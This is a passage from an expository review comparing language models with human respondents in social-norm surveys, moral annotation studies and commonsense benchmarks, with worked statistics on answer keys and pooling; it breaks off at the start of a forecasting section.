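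The survey in which GPT-4.5 came first combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and working on a laptop, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a family dinner. Strimling and colleagues used ratings from 555 participants, recruited in January 2023 with the aim of balancing gender, age, education and political views. Each participant rated ten behaviours in five situations. The researchers tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and three newer models that August.

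The paper reports each model's average distance from the survey means and the percentage of participants it beat, which converts into the number who did better than the model:

| Model | Average error | Participants who did better | Average error in whole numbers | Participants who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 3 | 0.85 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 5 | 0.88 | 12 |
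| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 11 | 0.95 | 22 |

By the same figures, the most accurate participant's ratings differed from the survey means by between 0.68 and 0.75 points on average, and about one participant in 25 had an average difference below 0.95. Participants rated different scenarios, and some sets may have been easier than others, so Strimling and colleagues also compared each participant with the models on that participant's own 50 scenarios. The results were nearly the same.

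GPT-5's estimates explained the most variance in the survey means, 91 percent compared with 89 percent for GPT-4.5, but were further from the means on average than GPT-4.5's. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates explained 82 percent. They clustered on a few values, such as 1.25 and 7.85, which made them somewhat less precise.

### How many participants GPT-4.5 is worth

Strimling and colleagues do not calculate how many participants, answering together, would match GPT-4.5. The rough figure of six mentioned earlier is a separate estimate, which applies the shortcut v/m to their published numbers:

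1. With a median standard error of 0.32 and about 40 ratings per scenario, the variance v of people's ratings is about 0.32² × 40 = 4.1.
2. GPT-4.5's average error is 0.68. If its errors are roughly normal, their standard deviation is 0.68/0.8 = 0.85, and their average square is about 0.73.
3. Subtracting the noise in the survey means, about 0.32² = 0.10, leaves a squared error m of about 0.62.
4. Dividing 4.1 by 0.62 gives 6.6.

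GPT-4.5 would then be about as accurate as the average answer of six or seven participants. The same calculation gives about five participants for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about four each for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The estimate can also be expressed in the survey's own units. Suppose that a panel of new participants rated the scenarios, and that the researchers scored the panel's average against the existing means:

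| People in the panel | Expected average error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0.36 |

GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is smaller than that of a panel of six participants but larger than that of a panel of seven. A typical participant's error is more than twice GPT-4.5's, and even the best of the 555 participants did slightly worse than the model.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful. The errors are not quite normally distributed, because GPT-4.5 made a few very large ones. Its ten largest errors range from 2.44 to 4.70 points, whereas the largest of 555 normal errors with the same average size would be about 2.7. Using the ten actual errors and treating the rest as normal raises the squared error to about 0.80 and lowers the estimate to just under six people. Rounding the model's answers to whole numbers, as participants had to, lowers it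 to about five.

The number of ratings per scenario is also uncertain. If 555 people each rated 50 of 555 scenarios, each scenario should have 50 ratings on average, not the 40 the paper reports. With 50, the variance would be 5.1 and the model would be worth about eight people. The estimate treats the median standard error as typical, although the standard errors range from 0.04 for near-unanimous scenarios to 0.53 for divisive ones. It also assumes that the panel takes a simple average of its ratings. A better way of combining them would probably reduce the model's worth by about one person.

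A reasonable range is therefore five to eight people. Strimling and colleagues have posted their data, so anyone could replace this estimate with a direct count by drawing panels from the ratings and scoring them against the remaining participants.

### Errors that the models share

GPT-4.5's largest errors involved ordinary behaviour. In this table, a minus sign means the model rated the behaviour less appropriate than people did.

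| Scenario | People's mean | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

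Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took "read in church" to mean reading hymns, prayers or scripture with the congregation, while the models rated it as reading alone during the service. They think mumbling scored badly because the word has unpleasant associations, although mumbling is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. The models may have overrated kissing there because films and books present it as romantic and rarely mention the people sitting nearby.

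Strimling and colleagues offer these explanations as speculation and connect them to a possible limit on what a system can learn about social life from text alone. The table only partly supports such a limit. GPT-5 rated reading in church above the human mean, so a model trained on text can avoid the error that the other three made. A model that misinterprets an ambiguous phrase may also have learned the norm. The cinema errors are better evidence of a limit because all four models erred in the same direction.

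Across all 555 scenarios, the correlations between two models' errors ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small part of this correlation comes from noise in the answer key. If the 40 people who rated a scenario happened to be unusually strict, every model will appear to have overrated it. Removing this shared noise, under the same assumptions as before, lowers the correlations to between about 0.22 and 0.54. The models therefore make many of the same mistakes, probably because they learned from similar text.

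### Ratings compared with estimates

The most serious objection to the ranking is that participants gave their own ratings while the model estimated an average. The score can't distinguish a participant who knows the majority's view but doesn't share it from one who doesn't know what other people think.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference, although elsewhere in the paper they say they designed their prompt to present the exact task that people had. Their main reply is that a rating is a report of a shared norm. To support this, they cite research on pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others think. They take this research as evidence that people try to infer others' attitudes when they make social judgments.

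That research supports the reply less than they suggest. If people often misjudge what others think, a person's own view can differ considerably from their estimate of the average view, so a study that collects only one has not measured the other.

The same four researchers addressed the objection in their 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, in which the 320 participants, like the models, estimated the averages. The six language models again clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme answers, treating the behaviour as right or wrong, even though the task was to estimate an average.

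So the mismatch between the tasks does not explain why models beat the average respondent, though it may explain part of the margin. Beating the average respondent also doesn't show that a model would beat every one of the 320. A few people may be very good at estimating others' opinions without sharing them, and they could score poorly in the first study and well in the second.

*LLM knowledge of social norms* describes the original contest as rigged in favour of humans, because human answers define the correct ones. But that rule favours the participants as a group, not an individual with unusual opinions. The blog post also criticises the researchers' publicity for treating a model's knowledge of norms as an inclination to follow them. People often break norms they know, and a model could likewise estimate every average correctly and still behave badly.

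### Pooling people, pooling models and mixing them

The 2026 study also compared averaging several people's estimates with averaging several models' estimates. Averaging improved people's estimates dramatically but models' estimates only a little, because different models, and repeated runs of the same model, made similar errors. Mixed groups of people and models did substantially better than either people or models alone.

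Extreme answers help explain why pooling people's answers improves accuracy so much. Suppose a behaviour has a mean rating of 6.3, and people asked to estimate that mean answer 9 if they approve of the behaviour and 0 if they don't. Every answer is far off, but if 70 percent of people approve, the average answer is exactly 6.3, because it reflects the share of people who approve, which no single answer can show.

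Pooling models helps less because their errors are correlated. In the first study, the four models' errors correlate at about 0.43 on average after correcting for noise in the key. By the formula for correlated errors, averaging even a very large number of such models would be only as accurate as averaging between two and two and a half independent ones. Averaging the estimates of all four models would give a squared error of roughly 0.48, which is about as accurate as averaging eight or nine participants. GPT-4.5 alone was as accurate as an average of between six and seven participants, so adding the other three models helps about as much as adding two people to a panel.

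A model can contribute much more when it joins people. With the best weights,

a model plus k people is as accurate as k + v/m people

where v/m is the number of people the model is worth. Ten participants have an expected squared error of 0.41. Adding GPT-4.5 to them would lower it to about 0.25, the same as adding six or seven more people. The formula holds when people's departures from the population mean are unrelated to the model's errors, and random sampling makes sure of that if they give their own ratings. When they estimate the average instead, they may all share a false belief about what others think. Their errors then need not cancel, so the success of the mixed groups in the 2026 study was a real finding and not a mathematical certainty.

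The mixed groups were better at finding out what Americans think. The study does not show whether mixing people and models would also help where most Americans are mistaken.

Abels and Lenaerts, in *Wisdom from Diversity*, found a similar contrast when they used news headlines to test people and models for bias. Majority voting raised people's accuracy from 55 to 61.1 percent and the models' from 61 to 65.2 percent. Restricting the vote to the strongest models raised its accuracy only to 65.4 percent. Voting could also make bias worse, as the models' combined answers showed a significant gender-related bias that only a minority of the models showed individually.

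The mixed groups in that study performed only at an intermediate level when their answers were simply averaged, although the longer version, *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), reports that hybrid crowds did better than the others. The method of combining answers evidently matters, because an equal-weight average lets many similar models outweigh a few people whose errors are different, which loses much of what the people add.

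### A survey in which most models rank below the median

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the norms survey. Of 35 language models ranked among 2,046 people, 25 fell below the human median. The best, the open model Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5 percent of people, while Claude 3 Opus outscored only about a third.

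The survey used 4,407 statements, ranging from plain facts ("A grain of sand is very small") to sayings such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Each person answered two yes-or-no questions about 50 of them: do you agree, and would most other people agree? Each statement received about 23 people's answers, and whatever at least half of them said about their own view became its majority answer. A respondent then gets two scores:

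- consensus, the share of statements on which their own opinion matches the majority's
- awareness, the share on which they correctly predict what the majority thinks

The final score is the square root of consensus times awareness, so someone with 80 percent consensus and 90 percent awareness scores about 85. Mixtral-8x22B scored 82.3, and the average model scored 71.9.

The contrast with the norms survey has several causes. One is that half of the survey score depends on the model's own opinion. Claude 3 Opus lost credit for disagreeing with the saying about showing up, even though it correctly predicted that most people would agree. But this can't explain most of the difference, because models' opinions differed from their predictions only about 10 percent of the time. Most models had roughly equal scores for consensus and awareness, so they were also fairly poor at predicting the majority.

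The yes-or-no format also helps people because it ignores differences in how strongly they lean the same way. In the norms survey, a participant who gives a 9 on the ten-point scale to behaviour with a mean of 7 misses by two points, but would have matched the majority if asked only whether the behaviour is appropriate. Much of GPT-4.5's lead comes from avoiding such misses.

Luck also plays a larger part. If someone has an 80 percent chance of matching the majority on each of 50 statements, their score will vary by about 6 points from one set of statements to another. So even if all participants were equally good, a model that was 3 points better on average would beat only about two-thirds of them. A rank of 64.5 percent is compatible with a modest but real advantage over the typical person, and it would be very hard for any model to reach a rank of 100 percent in this survey.

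Many of the 35 models are old, and some are tiny. Age explains at most part of the result, since the study also included GPT-5, and Flan-T5-XXL, a small open model, did about as well as one version of GPT-4. A tenfold increase in size went with a rise of 8.6 points, but scores did not correlate significantly with popularity among users who compare chatbots. People also had a small advantage, because each participant's own vote counted towards the majority. Nguyen and colleagues' conclusions held when they used another scoring method to allow for this.

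The two surveys' results are compatible because a model can be excellent at estimating respondents' average rating on a scale but mediocre at matching the majority on thousands of yes-or-no statements, many of them debatable sayings.

Nguyen and colleagues also used each model to simulate a population, treating a 90 percent probability of "yes" as 90 percent of people answering yes. They measured how commonsensical each statement was in that population by how close its members came to unanimity and how well they predicted one another's answers. The best models' scores for the statements correlated with the human scores at 0.41 to 0.43, while the scores from two random halves of the human respondents correlated at 0.60.

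The figure of 0.60 understates the highest score a model could reach, because it comes from comparing two half-sized groups, while the models are compared with the full group's scores. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the full group's scores have a reliability of about 0.75, so a perfect predictor could reach √0.75, or about 0.87. A separate group of people half as large as the full sample would reach about 0.67. The models were therefore further behind than the published comparison implies.

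The best single models explained up to 17 percent of the variance in the human scores, while a regression on all 35 models explained 36 percent on statements not used to fit it. This gain from pooling is larger than the small one in the 2026 norms study, probably because the 35 models were more varied and because the regression used human data to set each model's weight, which a plain average does not do.

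### Newer models and ninety societies

Language models have probably read more about Americans' norms than about most other people's. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5 and three models from 2026 on a much wider population. It used a survey, published in 2025 as *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios on a six-point scale from −2.5 to 2.5. About 70 percent of the respondents in a typical society were students, so the means don't represent whole nations.

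For each society, the models estimated the average rating of every scenario.

| Model | Average error within a society | Estimated differences between societies, as a share of the real ones | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 47% | 0.33 |

Claude Opus 4.6's error of 0.68 on a scale spanning five points is equivalent to about 1.2 on the American survey's scale, which spans nine. GPT-4.5's error in the American survey was 0.68. GPT-5, the only model in both studies, missed by 0.81 points in the American survey and by the equivalent of 1.6 points here. Part of the increase comes from a general tendency to rate behaviour as less acceptable than the respondents did.

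The models were still good at telling acceptable from unacceptable behaviour within a society. Their estimates correlated with the survey means across scenarios at 0.83 to 0.87. They were much worse at telling societies apart. Their estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as the measured ones, and for many scenarios their estimates were a poor guide to which societies were stricter.

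By a rough calculation, each model predicts which societies are stricter only about as well as one or two local people per society would. Eriksson and colleagues estimate that a perfect predictor would reach an average correlation of about 0.90 across societies, which implies that the survey means have a reliability of about 0.81. A typical mean came from 54 ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula then implies that the answers of one randomly chosen person per society would correlate with the survey means at about 0.24, and the averages of two people per society at about 0.33. This estimate treats all societies as if they had 54 ratings per scenario. Some had far fewer, so a single person per society would probably do somewhat better than 0.24.

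Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues predicted from the GPT-5 results that models would do better on behaviour that people object to as vulgar, and confirmed this in the three newer models. They suggest the reason is that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in attitudes to vulgarity than in attitudes to reading a newspaper. They treat this explanation as provisional because they had only 15 behaviours.

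Prompting in local languages improved the results only modestly. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced the differences between the two societies' ratings, whether prompted in English or Arabic. Errors were smaller for richer and more developed societies, but much of that pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied across scenarios.

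When the prompt named no society, the models' answers most resembled their answers for the United States in three of four cases, and for Australia in the fourth. These default answers were not especially close to the American respondents' actual answers, with the United States ranking between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 surveyed societies.

The newer models were not consistently better than GPT-5. GPT-5.4 had larger errors and a lower correlation across societies, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest errors but the lowest correlation. The models ran with different amounts of reasoning, so the differences may not reflect each model's best performance.

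Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models how norms had changed over twenty years and compared the answers with an earlier survey in 26 of the societies. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65 percent of 120 scenarios, while the other three models got it right for between 46 and 52 percent. Always guessing that norms had loosened would have been right 56 percent of the time.

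## Moral annotation studies that score models against majority labels

In annotation studies, people and models read tweets, news passages or forum posts, and either mark which moral values a text expresses or judge the behaviour it describes. Most texts have only a few annotators, and researchers often combine their labels by majority vote. The choice of answer key matters even more here than in the norm surveys, because people often disagree about whether a text has any moral content.

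### A strict majority key

In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) tested how well six language models detect moral values in Reddit comments. The values were the five in moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people moralise: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). "Respect your elders", for example, appeals to authority. Two to six annotators labelled each comment, and a majority vote with a 50 percent threshold decided which values the answer key listed.

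GPT-4 did best, with an F1 score of 0.55. It found 70 percent of the values in the key, but slightly fewer than half of the values it reported were there. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) cites the study as concluding that language models are superior to people. That conclusion is compatible with a score of 0.55 if individual annotators match the key even less well.

Skorski and Landowska object that the strict majority key leaves out nuanced moral content and keeps the less ambiguous cases. Bulla and colleagues had also removed many contested comments before computing the key. They dropped all comments on French politics because annotators agreed too little about them. They also dropped comments labelled both as non-moral and as expressing a moral value, comments with a single annotator, and labels that annotators were unsure of. About half of the everyday and American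 political comments remained.

Majority voting removes faint moral content from the labels. If 30 percent of people would notice an appeal to loyalty in a comment, a majority of three annotators will mark it only 22 percent of the time. Other researchers use an inclusive rule, under which one annotator's mark is enough, and the same appeal is labeled 66 percent of the time. A model that notices the appeal will usually be scored as raising a false alarm under the majority rule and as correct under the inclusive one. In an earlier study that used the inclusive rule, Skorski and Landowska found that models missed more moral content than expected.

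Removing contested comments doesn't necessarily favour models. Restricting the GLUE test to unanimous examples raised the crowdworkers' scores more than BERT's. The objection therefore limits the result to fairly clear cases, but it doesn't show that people would have outperformed the models on the contested ones.

Skorski and Landowska also criticise the ranking of annotators by leave-one-out scoring as statistically weak. When a comment has only two annotators, each is scored against the other's label alone.

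### Estimating a hidden label

Skorski and Landowska replace the vote with a version of the Dawid-Skene model, a statistical method for combining labels from annotators of unequal reliability. The method assumes that each text either expresses a value or doesn't, and that nobody observes which. It gives each annotator two error rates, one for missing the value when it is present and one for seeing it when it is absent. For a given text,

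probability that the value is present ∝ share of texts that express it × the probability of each annotator's label if it is present

The method compares this product with the corresponding product calculated as if the value were absent. It estimates the error rates and the hidden labels together, starting from a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. It gives more weight to annotators who often agree with reliable colleagues.

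Suppose that 20 percent of texts express loyalty, and that each annotator marks it in half of those texts and wrongly marks it in 10 percent of the rest. If one of three annotators marks a text, a majority vote labels it "no loyalty", while the method gives a 28 percent chance that loyalty is present. If two mark it, the chance is 78 percent. The method therefore records how uncertain each label is.

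The study covered tweets, Reddit comments and news passages, with more than 250,000 annotations in all. The researchers treated each language model as one more annotator and ranked it alongside the humans by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on texts that express a moral value and the accuracy on texts that don't. The three main models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, typically ranked in the top quarter.

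The rankings vary by value. Six trained coders labelled the Reddit comments, and the published percentiles convert into these places among seven:

| Value | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Sanctity | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Authority | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Loyalty | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| Fairness | 2nd | 5th | 5th |
| Any moral content | 4th | 7th | 7th |

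Two models came last at the simplest task, deciding whether a comment has any moral content. This is probably because a false alarm on any one of the five values is enough to mark a comment as moral. If false alarms were independent across values, Llama 4 Maverick's published rates mean it would wrongly find at least one value in about 66 percent of comments that contain none, compared with 26 percent for the average coder. Both figures are probably too high, because false alarms tend to cluster on the same comments, but the difference should remain.

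Across all the data, models missed 19.4 percent of the moral values and people missed 52.7 percent. Models marked a value as present 16.1 percent of the time when it was absent, and people did so 10.1 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to texts that express a value and texts that don't, however rare the value is. Under plain accuracy, the average annotator would beat the models on any value that fewer than about 15 percent of texts express.

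Whether the annotators missed moral content or the models marked too much depends on what counts as expressing a value. In one post, someone asks whether France's president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No annotator marked any moral content, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority. An independent expert reviewed selected posts in which the model had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and agreed with the model on most of them. This is some evidence from outside the pool of annotators, but it comes from one expert and covers only posts where the model found more.

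The method also lets each model influence its own key. In the loyalty example, if one of three annotators marks loyalty in the text, a model with roughly the error rates above that marks it too raises the chance that loyalty is present from 28 to 66 percent, changing the probable answer from "no" to "yes". People's labels also influence the key, but each person labels only some of the texts, while the model labels all of them. The news passages averaged only 1.3 human annotations each, so the model supplied over 40 percent of their labels. The main models' high ranks on that collection, often above the 90th percentile, are therefore the least reliable. GPT-5 mini, which the researchers tested only on the news passages, ranked near the middle on three of the five values.

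The hidden label is still an aggregate of the annotators' labels. The formula assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true label, so if most annotators misread irony in the same way, the inferred label will reproduce their misreading. The rankings support the claim that models beat the average annotator on most individual values, but they can't show that a model beats the annotators' aggregate, because that aggregate largely determines what counts as correct.

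### Correlation with mean ratings

An earlier result did much to create the impression that language models share human moral judgment. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios from psychological studies with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, a review of such studies, each prompt included four rated examples drawn from a separate set of 16.

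The correlation is this high partly because of the choice of scenarios. As *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) notes, they ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person, and a wide range makes the order easy to predict. If the scenarios had been half as spread out and the model's errors just as large, the correlation would have been about 0.84.

A correlation with mean ratings also does not show how well the model predicts any one person's ratings. By the attenuation formula, the model's correlation with one person's ratings is 0.95 times the square root of a single rater's reliability. The table shows this correlation for three possible reliabilities, assuming the published averages are exact population means.

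| Correlation between two people | One person with the means | The model with one person | People the model is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 4 |

In all three cases the model tracks the means better than a typical person does, which fits the claim that it beats the average respondent. But the same 0.95 could mean that the model tracks them as well as the average rating of four people or of 22, depending on how much people differ. Means also don't show how people disagree, since a scenario can get a middling average because everyone finds it middling or because half the people condemn it and half don't.

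A model can match people's average answers without varying as people do. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) ran GPT-3.5 repeatedly on questions from 14 psychological studies. They could not analyse six of the studies because different runs gave nearly identical answers, even to questions about moral philosophy and political orientation.

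A model's ratings can also correlate highly with people's and still have large errors. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports on a study that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. These differences are a good reason not to substitute a model's ratings for a survey's averages. But the average respondent's ratings would also miss most of the averages, so the differences don't show that the models did worse than the average respondent.

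### Scoring the whole distribution

Researchers can avoid both votes and means by comparing the full spread of answers. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, did this with 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that *Scruples* drew on. The dilemmas had 51,776 judgments, or 32 each on average, that the author's behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it and calculated

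distance = |share of people answering "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that are "acceptable"|

If 60 percent of people find the behaviour acceptable and the model labels it acceptable every time, the distance is 0.40. The model would still get full marks if it were scored against the majority label.

The average distance was 0.25 for the leading GPT models and 0.22 for a council that pooled the answers of several models. The models' answers were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the distance rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models. On these dilemmas, the GPT models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

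For comparison, the next table shows the expected distances for two simple programs and for very small panels. These distances are calculated for dilemmas spread uniformly from an even split to unanimity, as the study's nearly were, without allowing for chance variation in the recorded shares.

| Share of people in the majority | Always the majority verdict | "Acceptable" half of the time | One random person | Two random people |
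|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 60–70% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 80–90% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 90–100% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| All dilemmas | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A program that always matched the majority label would have an average distance of 0.25, the same as the leading GPT models. Those models did better than one random person and about as well as a panel of two. A panel of three would reach about 0.19, which is better than even the council. Russo and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their figures imply that the better models beat the average respondent by a modest margin.

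Some of the distance may arise because people judged the original posts while models read retellings, which may have lost details. To keep models from recognising posts they had seen in training, Russo and colleagues had another model retell each dilemma, and kept only the 7.2 percent of retellings that it never identified as coming from the forum. Chance also contributes, since two groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by about 0.10 on average. Unlike the estimated ceiling in *Scruples*, a raw distance does not allow for this noise.

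The settings that best match the distribution of human answers can be the worst for matching majority labels. Every model came closer to the human shares at a temperature of 1 than at 0, where it gives nearly the same answer each time. GPT-4o mini's distance, for example, was 0.34 at 0 and 0.25 at 1. Choosing the most probable answer, which let the chess networks outplay their teachers, removes this variation between answers. A distributional score rewards that variation, but scoring against one rater at a time does not.

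Russo and colleagues also compared the values that models and people cited in their explanations. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all the values they cited, compared with 35.2 percent for people's ten most common. When the researchers prompted models with sets of values that people tend to cite on a topic, the average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.08 overall and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. A coin toss would do almost as well on the most divided dilemmas, but its average distance overall would be 0.25, so the sets of values evidently helped models tell divided dilemmas from easy ones. However, the sets came from the same collection of human explanations, so the method still needs a test on new data.

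### Verdicts on Reddit

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, tested seven models, most of them now old, on 10,826 posts from the same forum. The models chose among the forum's five verdicts on who was in the wrong. The study scored their choices against the forum's official verdict, which is the one given in the comment with the most net upvotes. This is not a majority label, since a comment may also attract votes by being early or funny.

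The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement at chance level. GPT-4 had the highest agreement with the key (0.34) and Mistral 7B the lowest (−0.52). Agreement between models was also poor, with no pair above 0.33, although GPT-4 and Claude Haiku were very consistent with themselves (0.85 and 0.89). In one post, a woman refused to buy an emergency contraceptive for her socially anxious sister, and the seven models gave four different verdicts. The top comment blamed the post's author because so much was at stake for the sister, which most of the models' responses overlooked.

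In 76.4 percent of the posts, the verdict in the key is that only the other party is to blame. A program that always gave this verdict would match the key 76.4 percent of the time, but its alpha would be about −0.10. By a rough calculation from the published figures, GPT-4 matched the key only 73 or 74 percent of the time. GPT-4 has slightly lower accuracy than the program but a much higher alpha, because alpha largely discounts matches that would be expected just from one verdict being so common.

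Sachdeva and van Nuenen also found that the more models chose a verdict, the larger the share of commenters who chose it. They conclude that the models together approximate the community's consensus, although individual models agree poorly with it. Disagreement among models is therefore a useful sign that people disagree too. But this pattern is an average over many posts, so the models as a group could still often misjudge the split on a particular post. The study doesn't score individual commenters against the answer key, so it can't show whether any model beats the average commenter.

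### One verdict on different grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* tests models on 500 ETHICS dataset items that three annotators each relabelled. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88.3 to 88.9 percent of the items. The annotators agreed with one another 88.1 percent of the time.

A majority is easier to match than one person, so these results don't show that the models did slightly better than people. With three annotators and two possible labels, pairwise agreement of 88.1 percent means that all three agreed on about 82 percent of the items. The average annotator then matched the majority about 94 percent of the time, partly because their own vote counted toward it. If the models sided with the majority on at least half of the split items, they agreed with a single annotator between 83 and 89 percent of the time, which is roughly level with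 one annotator or somewhat below.

The annotators and models also gave reasons for their judgments. In one item, the question "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" gets the reply "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Scoring against the majority verdict gives full credit for rejecting the excuse, whichever of these reasons is given.

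Models and annotators can reject the same excuse for different reasons, and those reasons can lead to different verdicts in other cases. In one example, someone says he shouldn't have to walk the dog today because he walked it yesterday. All the annotators rejected this excuse as irrelevant. Several models rejected it as morally wrong, which seems to be the wrong reason, and one model accepted it. A high score against majority labels is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will judge new kinds of cases than cases like those in the test.

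Annotators also disagreed about which principles an act violated. On a scale from 0 to 1, two annotators' choices overlapped by 0.42, and the overlap between an annotator and a model was only slightly lower, at 0.35. A majority label therefore hides disagreement among the people who produced it.

### The studies side by side

The last column of this table shows whether each result supports the claim that a model beats the average respondent. None of the results can support the claim that a model beats the respondents' aggregate. The Reddit study that uses the top comment as its answer key doesn't score the commenters' combined verdict, and the other studies take their answer keys from the respondents' own answers.

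| Study | Answer key | Respondents per item | Human comparison | Better than the average respondent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla and colleagues | Majority label | 2 to 6 | Individual annotators | Yes, on the clearer cases |
| Skorski and Landowska | Estimated hidden label, partly set by the model | About 1.3 to 3.8 on average | Rank among annotators | Yes, for most single values |
| Dillion and colleagues | Mean rating | Samples from earlier studies | Correlation with the means | Probably, but not tested directly |
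| Russo and colleagues | Share of people giving each verdict | About 32 on average | The human distribution | Yes for the better models, by the calculation above |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Top-voted comment | One comment, chosen by votes | Agreement with the key | Not shown |
| *Agreement Is Not Alignment* | Majority label | 3 | Agreement between annotators | No, roughly level or below |

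## Forecasting questions that test models and crowds against outcomes

If people and models estimate the chance that a government will fall by June, the outcome shows whose estimate was better. Researchers can score individual people, their pooled forecast and a model against that outcome, and so test separately whether the model beats the average respondent and whether it beats the respondents' aggregate.

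### The Brier score

Most of this research uses the Brier score, which is squared error applied to probabilities. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, gives the usual definition. A forecast of p for a yes-or-no event scores

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers average this over many questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

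Suppose that three people put the chance of an event at 90, 60 and 30 percent, and a model puts it at 55 percent.

| | Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Score with the mean forecast as key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Person B | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Person C | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average of the three scores | | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
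| The mean forecast | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0 |
| The model | 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.0025 |

The model beats the average forecaster whether or not the event happens, but it beats the mean forecast only if the event doesn't happen. If forecasts are scored against the mean forecast instead of the outcome, the model does worse than the mean either way.

One question is weak evidence of skill. If the event's real chance was 60 percent, the mean forecast was exactly right, but the model would still score better 40 percent of the time. The mean forecast's expected advantage is only 0.0025 per question, and it would take about 1,500 such questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error. Several of the comparisons below use fewer than 100 questions, so any that show no significant difference may have used too few questions to detect one.

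### Models against ordinary forecasters

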